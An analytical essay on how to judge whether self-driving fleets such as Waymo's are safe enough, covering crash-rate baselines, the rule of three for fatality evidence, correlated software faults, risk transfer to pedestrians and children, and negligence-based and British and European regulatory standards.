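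Results also differ by city. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* gives reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco, with a 4 per cent increase in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two analyses measure different outcomes over different periods, but the choice of baseline probably matters too. Waymo adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of the city where its cars drive, and Scanlon and colleagues cite a finding that this raised the expected rate in San Francisco by over 30 per cent. If the baseline were 30 per cent higher, the IIHS's 35 per cent reduction would become 50 per cent.

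The reductions also vary by type of crash. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, and Waymo had 15. Front-to-rear crashes fell much less, from 169 to 88. The IIHS results may explain this smaller reduction, because they show that Waymo cars ran into the vehicle in front 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40 per cent less often.

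Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of human drivers', even though they have become rarer. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types, explains that a type's share falls only if its rate falls by a larger percentage than the total rate, so a larger share is not evidence of greater danger.

Waymo's record is encouraging for Kalra and Groves's forecast but tests only part of it. Waymo's fleet, the most widely deployed, is much more than 10 per cent safer than human drivers, so regulators have not yet had to decide about a large fleet that is barely safer. The record also covers only 271 million miles. Americans drive 3.3 trillion miles a year, or 271 million about every 43 minutes. At the national death rate, human drivers would have killed about three people over that distance, so savings of hundreds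 of thousands of lives are still a projection.

### Which human drivers?

"Safer than a human driver" means different things depending on which drivers, cars and roads it refers to. Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a lawyer, describe a new automated car on quiet city streets in good weather. It would be unfair to compare it with the average American vehicle, which is 12 years old and sometimes driven in snow, at twilight or by someone drunk. The type of road alone makes a large difference. In Pennsylvania, for example, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type as on the safest.

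Waymo's comparison deals with some of this by leaving out motorways, using local crash records and adjusting for where the cars drive. It can't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages, and it provides no evidence about snow, since none of the cities gets much.

Whether to include drunk and distracted drivers in the human benchmark is a question of principle as well as measurement. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, notes that a car as safe as the average driver is "somewhere between drunk and sober". He used a study that had recorded over 3,500 American drivers on video to estimate how often people crash when they are sober, rested, attentive and cautious. These model drivers had 13.5 crashes per million miles, a third fewer than the 20.2 for all driving. Nearly all of the reduction came from attention and caution.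 Being sober made almost no difference, though most of the crashes were minor and alcohol presumably matters more in fatal ones.

A regulator should compare a fleet with the drivers it replaces, including drunk ones, to estimate its effect on total harm, and with a better driver to judge whether the computer drives acceptably. Lowering the human injury rate used for comparison by a third, from 3.77 to 2.51, would cut Waymo's advantage from 82 to 73 per cent. Also removing the baseline's correction for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report would cut it to 61 per cent. These adjustments are crude, but they suggest that Waymo's lead over human drivers in injury crashes doesn't depend on an inflated baseline. A fleet only 10 per cent safer than average would do worse than the baseline if the baseline were lowered by a third.

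Vehicle age matters because new cars have safety equipment that would also help human drivers. Suppose that people driving old cars kill 100 people, that they would kill 80 in new cars with automatic emergency braking, and that a computer driving the same new cars would kill 90. The computer-driven fleet has a positive risk balance compared with the old cars, even though it kills more people than human drivers would in the new ones. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims that addresses vehicle age, led by the insurer Swiss Re in collaboration with the company. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent models.

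The unit of measurement can mislead too. An average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide with each other, they have had one crash in 200 miles. A robotaxi that travels 100 miles and collides with somebody else's car has had one crash in 100 miles. The robotaxi's crash rate is twice as high, even though it and each human driver had one collision in 100 miles. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles, rather than crashes, for both robotaxis and human drivers.

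### The rule of three

Deaths are the outcome that people care about most, and the hardest to measure because they are rare. Koopman and Widen use an American rate of one death per 74 million miles. If a fleet's death rate per mile is r and deaths occur independently, the chance of no deaths in n miles is

P(no deaths) = e^(−rn).

The chance of a fleet recording no deaths falls to 5 per cent when rn, the expected number of deaths, is about 3, a result known as the rule of three. Human drivers average about one death per 74 million miles, so a fleet exactly as dangerous would have only a 5 per cent chance of covering 3 × 74 = 222 million miles without a death. If a fleet does so, a statistician can say with 95 per cent confidence that it is no worse than human drivers. A clean record after only 74 million miles would be weak evidence, because a fleet no better than human drivers would have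 a 37 per cent chance of achieving it.

Any death raises the distance required.

| Deaths in the fleet's record | Miles needed to show it is no worse than human drivers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 222 million |
| 1 | 351 million |
| 2 | 466 million |
| 3 | 574 million |

The distance also depends on the baseline death rate. Scanlon and colleagues give a 2024 rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, which raises the first figure to 250 million miles. Koopman and Widen put Britain's rate at one death per 192 million miles, which would make the figure 576 million miles.

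Waymo has now driven more than 222 million miles, but the rule also requires a record without deaths. The company does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes and says it has not yet driven far enough for one to be statistically significant. If one of its roughly three crashes with serious injury or death was fatal, it would need 351 million miles by this calculation. The national rate is also a poor baseline for cars that drive mostly on city streets.

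Kalra and Groves's threshold is far harder to check. A fleet that is 10 per cent safer than human drivers would have to drive about 20 billion miles to have an even chance of showing, at 95 per cent confidence, that it is safer at all. Human drivers would kill 270 people over that distance. No regulator could demand that evidence before deployment, so a policy of allowing cars that are 10 per cent safer has to rely on simulations, or on minor crashes to estimate the rate of fatal ones.

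### The same driver in every car

The rule of three assumes that the risk stays constant, but developers keep changing the software. Suppose a fleet covers its 222 million miles under ten successive versions, each driving a tenth of the distance. The newest version's record of 22 million miles without a death rules out only a death rate more than ten times that of human drivers. Adding the older versions' miles strengthens the evidence if the new version is at least as safe as they were, but the regulator is still trying to find out whether it is.

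Waymo pools crash data across its software releases, as researchers did for earlier safety equipment from different manufacturers. It uses separate tests to approve each new release, and later uses the crash data to check those tests. This is reasonable if the tests are good, but the crash data alone can't justify the next update.

The rule also assumes that deaths are independent. Two human drivers rarely make the same mistake at the same moment, but a faulty update reaches every car at once. Correlated results raised the same difficulty for the long-run argument. Suppose that a fleet has one hidden fault that appears on average once in a billion miles and kills 50 people before anyone can withdraw the software. The fleet would average one death per 20 million miles, nearly four times the human rate, but would have an 80 per cent chance of driving 222 million miles without a death.

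Faults have already affected many cars at once, though with much milder results. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an incident in which a concert overloaded the mobile phone network and a group of robotaxis stopped on an unrelated street. They ask what would happen after an earthquake. A safety engineer can limit the damage from a faulty update by releasing it to a few cars first, but this doesn't help when an outside event affects all of them.

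### When a lower total is not enough

Koopman and Widen accept that a fleet should lower total harm, but argue that this is not enough. In one of their examples, automation halves the number of road deaths, but every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also quote Goodall, who wrote that an automated vehicle that killed 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians might be unacceptable, even though it saved a net 900 lives.

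Both are cases of risk transfer, in which danger shifts from one group to another while the total falls. In the school bus example, the deaths also all follow one pattern, which can happen without risk transfer. Suppose that human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, five of them children at school buses. A fleet that killed 500 such children a year and nobody else would raise those children's risk a hundredfold. A fleet that killed only four people a year, all of them children at school buses, would make even these children slightly safer, so nobody could object to it on the ground of risk transfer.

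Koopman and Widen would still object if the manufacturer could fix the fault at reasonable cost. Engineers can use a pattern in the deaths to work out where to look, and a lower total does not excuse leaving a known fault unrepaired. A maximiser can agree that the fault should be repaired, since the repair saves lives, and would disagree only about whether to take the cars off the road in the meantime.

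According to Waymo's own figures, its cars have not transferred risk to the groups it counts. Injury crashes fell by 93 per cent for pedestrians, 86 per cent for cyclists and 82 per cent for motorcyclists. But Waymo doesn't publish separate figures for children, road workers or wheelchair users, who are among the groups Koopman and Widen worry about, and the total for pedestrians could fall even if harm to a small group rose.

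Crash figures also leave out harm that involves no crash. Koopman and Widen write that San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. None definitely injured anyone, but a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine could cause someone to die in a burning building, and a comparison of crashes would not include that death. Eleven of the 74 incidents happened around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with many emergency calls.

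A fleet with a lower crash rate per mile can still increase total crashes if it adds enough traffic. If Waymo's injury crash rate is 82 per cent lower than that of human drivers, 100 robotaxi miles produce as many injury crashes as 18 human miles. The fleet therefore lowers the total only if those 100 miles replace more than 18 miles of human driving. Waymo is wrong to argue that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80 per cent to cause a net increase in crashes. Most taxi trips probably replace other car journeys, but a trip that replaces a bus ride adds to the risk, because the bus would have run anyway.

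### What a reasonable driver would have done

Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* gives a harsher version of the school bus example. In it, American road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all the victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, hit by cars that were speeding and had just run a red light. Besides shifting risk onto children, the cars have driven in a way that would probably send a human driver to prison.

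Driving is legally negligent if it falls short of the care a person of ordinary prudence would have taken. A driver who runs a red light and kills a pedestrian can't defend herself by pointing to 30 years of safe driving. Koopman and Widen want the same to hold for a computer driver. After each crash, a court would ask what an attentive and unimpaired human driver would have done in that situation. The manufacturer would be liable for how the car drove unless the computer reduced the danger as well as such a driver would have.

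Suppose that an automated fleet prevents 80 of the 100 deaths that human drivers would have caused in a city, but causes five others that any attentive driver would have avoided. Total deaths fall from 100 to 25. Under the reasonable-driver standard, the manufacturer pays for the five deaths and gets no credit for the 80 it prevented. The standard does not forbid the fleet, but it makes a life-saving product more expensive, which a defender of maximising may find perverse. However, it also gives the manufacturer a reason to prevent such deaths, which a positive risk balance alone does not, and gives the victims' families someone to hold to account.

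Holding an automated car to the standard of a human driver may be too lenient in some cases, because a computer that never looks away may be able to stop in time when no human could. In a later essay, Koopman instead asks whether the car could reasonably have avoided the crash, whoever was to blame. If another driver runs a red light and the automated car has time to stop but doesn't, he counts this as a failure by the automated car.

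US federal regulators already act on particular faults without calculating total harm. Tesla, for example, had to recall driving software that it had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. Koopman and Widen note that regulators have not historically considered whether a vehicle has a positive risk balance as a whole when making decisions about safety defects.

Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) argue in *Ethics of automated vehicles* that cars should not always obey traffic rules, because speeding or mounting the pavement can sometimes reduce danger. They want governments, with help from citizens, to define a goal function that cars would use to decide when to break a rule. This is still an objective function whose weights are difficult to choose, but a public body would choose them instead of a manufacturer.

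### What delay costs

Developers need time to meet each extra condition, and people die on the roads in the meantime. Scanlon and colleagues count 39,345 deaths on American roads in 2024, or 108 a day. They also report that airbags saved an estimated 50,457 lives between 1975 and 2017, while researchers have attributed 320 deaths to them up to the start of 2009. Banning airbags until they were harmless would have caused far more deaths than it prevented. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the association of American state road-safety offices, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected automated cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

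However, a fleet can prevent only the deaths that would have happened on the miles it replaces, so the 108 deaths a day cannot all be attributed to delaying any particular fleet. At the national rate, about three deaths would be expected over all the miles in Waymo's record. The harm from delay becomes large when a fleet is ready to expand.

Goodall's figures can illustrate the stakes for a large fleet. Suppose that deploying the fleet would prevent 1,000 occupant deaths a year but cause 100 extra pedestrian deaths. Engineers would need a year to fix the fault that endangers pedestrians, whether or not the cars were in use. For that year, the regulator could restrict the cars to roads with few pedestrians, which would still prevent 600 occupant deaths and cause only 10 extra pedestrian deaths.

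| Policy for the first year | Occupant deaths | Pedestrian deaths | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy everywhere | 1,000 fewer | 100 more | 900 |
| Deploy on roads with few pedestrians | 600 fewer | 10 more | 590 |
| Wait for the correction | No change | No change | 0 |

An outcome-maximising rule would require deploying the fleet everywhere, while a strict ban on risk transfer would require waiting, which would result in 900 more deaths. That is a serious loss, and anyone who supports the ban has to argue either that it is justified or that the ban should have exceptions when the stakes are high enough.

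Part of Koopman and Widen's argument concerns what the public will tolerate, and a maximiser can include that in the calculation. Suppose public anger over the pedestrian deaths might shut the fleet down for three years after the correction, a period in which it would have saved 1,000 lives a year. Deploying everywhere is then worse than waiting if the chance of a shutdown is above 30 per cent. It is worse than the restricted deployment if it makes a shutdown more likely by over about 10 percentage points. Neither figure seems implausible after what happened to Uber and Cruise, so the restricted deployment may well save the most lives.

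But this protects pedestrians only if enough people are angry on their behalf. If newspapers ignored the deaths, the calculation would again favour deploying everywhere. An objection based on fairness doesn't depend on publicity, and it is strongest when the people who gain are not the people who lose. If everybody rides in the cars and walks beside them equally often, the argument from acceptance in advance supports the fleet, but if most of the pedestrians can't afford the fare, they bear a danger for the benefit of others.

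Koopman thinks a fleet that is no worse than human drivers on average should not be held back just to lower that average further. He borrows the economist Herbert Simon's idea of "satisficing", in which a design has to meet several separate minimum standards instead of achieving the highest possible score. His standards include a positive risk balance, no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group, and obedience to road rules except where breaking them is justified. Because each standard must be met separately, a very low death rate for passengers can't make up for running red lights.

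### European and British standards

An expert group that advised the European Commission in 2020 went further than the German rule. Reed and colleagues quote its first recommendation, that automated vehicles should at least cause no more physical harm to their own users, or to other road users they interact with, than conventional driving inflicts "on these groups". Koopman and Widen take this to mean that no category of road user may be worse off, even if total harm falls. The group also suggested that automated vehicles should help correct existing inequalities in risk.

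The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to set out the details in a statement of safety principles. Under the Act, the principles aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer with the vehicles than without them. In the summer of 2025, the Department for Transport asked for evidence on what the principles should contain. The government planned to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027.

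The first aim uses an existing legal standard, the competent and careful driver. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below what would be expected of such a driver, and dangerous if it falls far below. The standard is similar to Koopman and Widen's reasonable driver, but they use theirs to decide who pays after a crash, and the 2024 Act uses its standard to decide which vehicles may drive.

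The three standards can disagree about the same fleet.

| Fleet | German rule 2 | European recommendation | Aims of the British Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% fewer crashes than average drivers, for every group | Passes | Passes | Fails the first if careful drivers crash a third less than average |
| 1,000 fewer occupant deaths, 100 more pedestrian deaths | Passes | Fails | Could pass both |

The Act's two aims do not require every group to benefit. The Law Commission, which advised on the legislation, recommended against shifting risk onto vulnerable groups, and ministers could still include that safeguard in the principles.

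Regulators who check whether a fleet harms particular groups will have to decide which groups count. The more groups they test, the more likely it is that one will seem worse off by chance. If a fleet made no difference to any of 20 groups, and a statistician tested each one separately at the usual 5 per cent level, there would be a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Real harm to a small group is just as easy to miss, because small groups yield little evidence. To show that a fleet is no worse than human drivers for a group that suffers one in ten road deaths, the rule of three requires 2.2 billion miles without a death in that group. A regulator who demanded this proof would keep every present fleet off the road, while one who waited for proof of harm might act only after many people in a small group had died.
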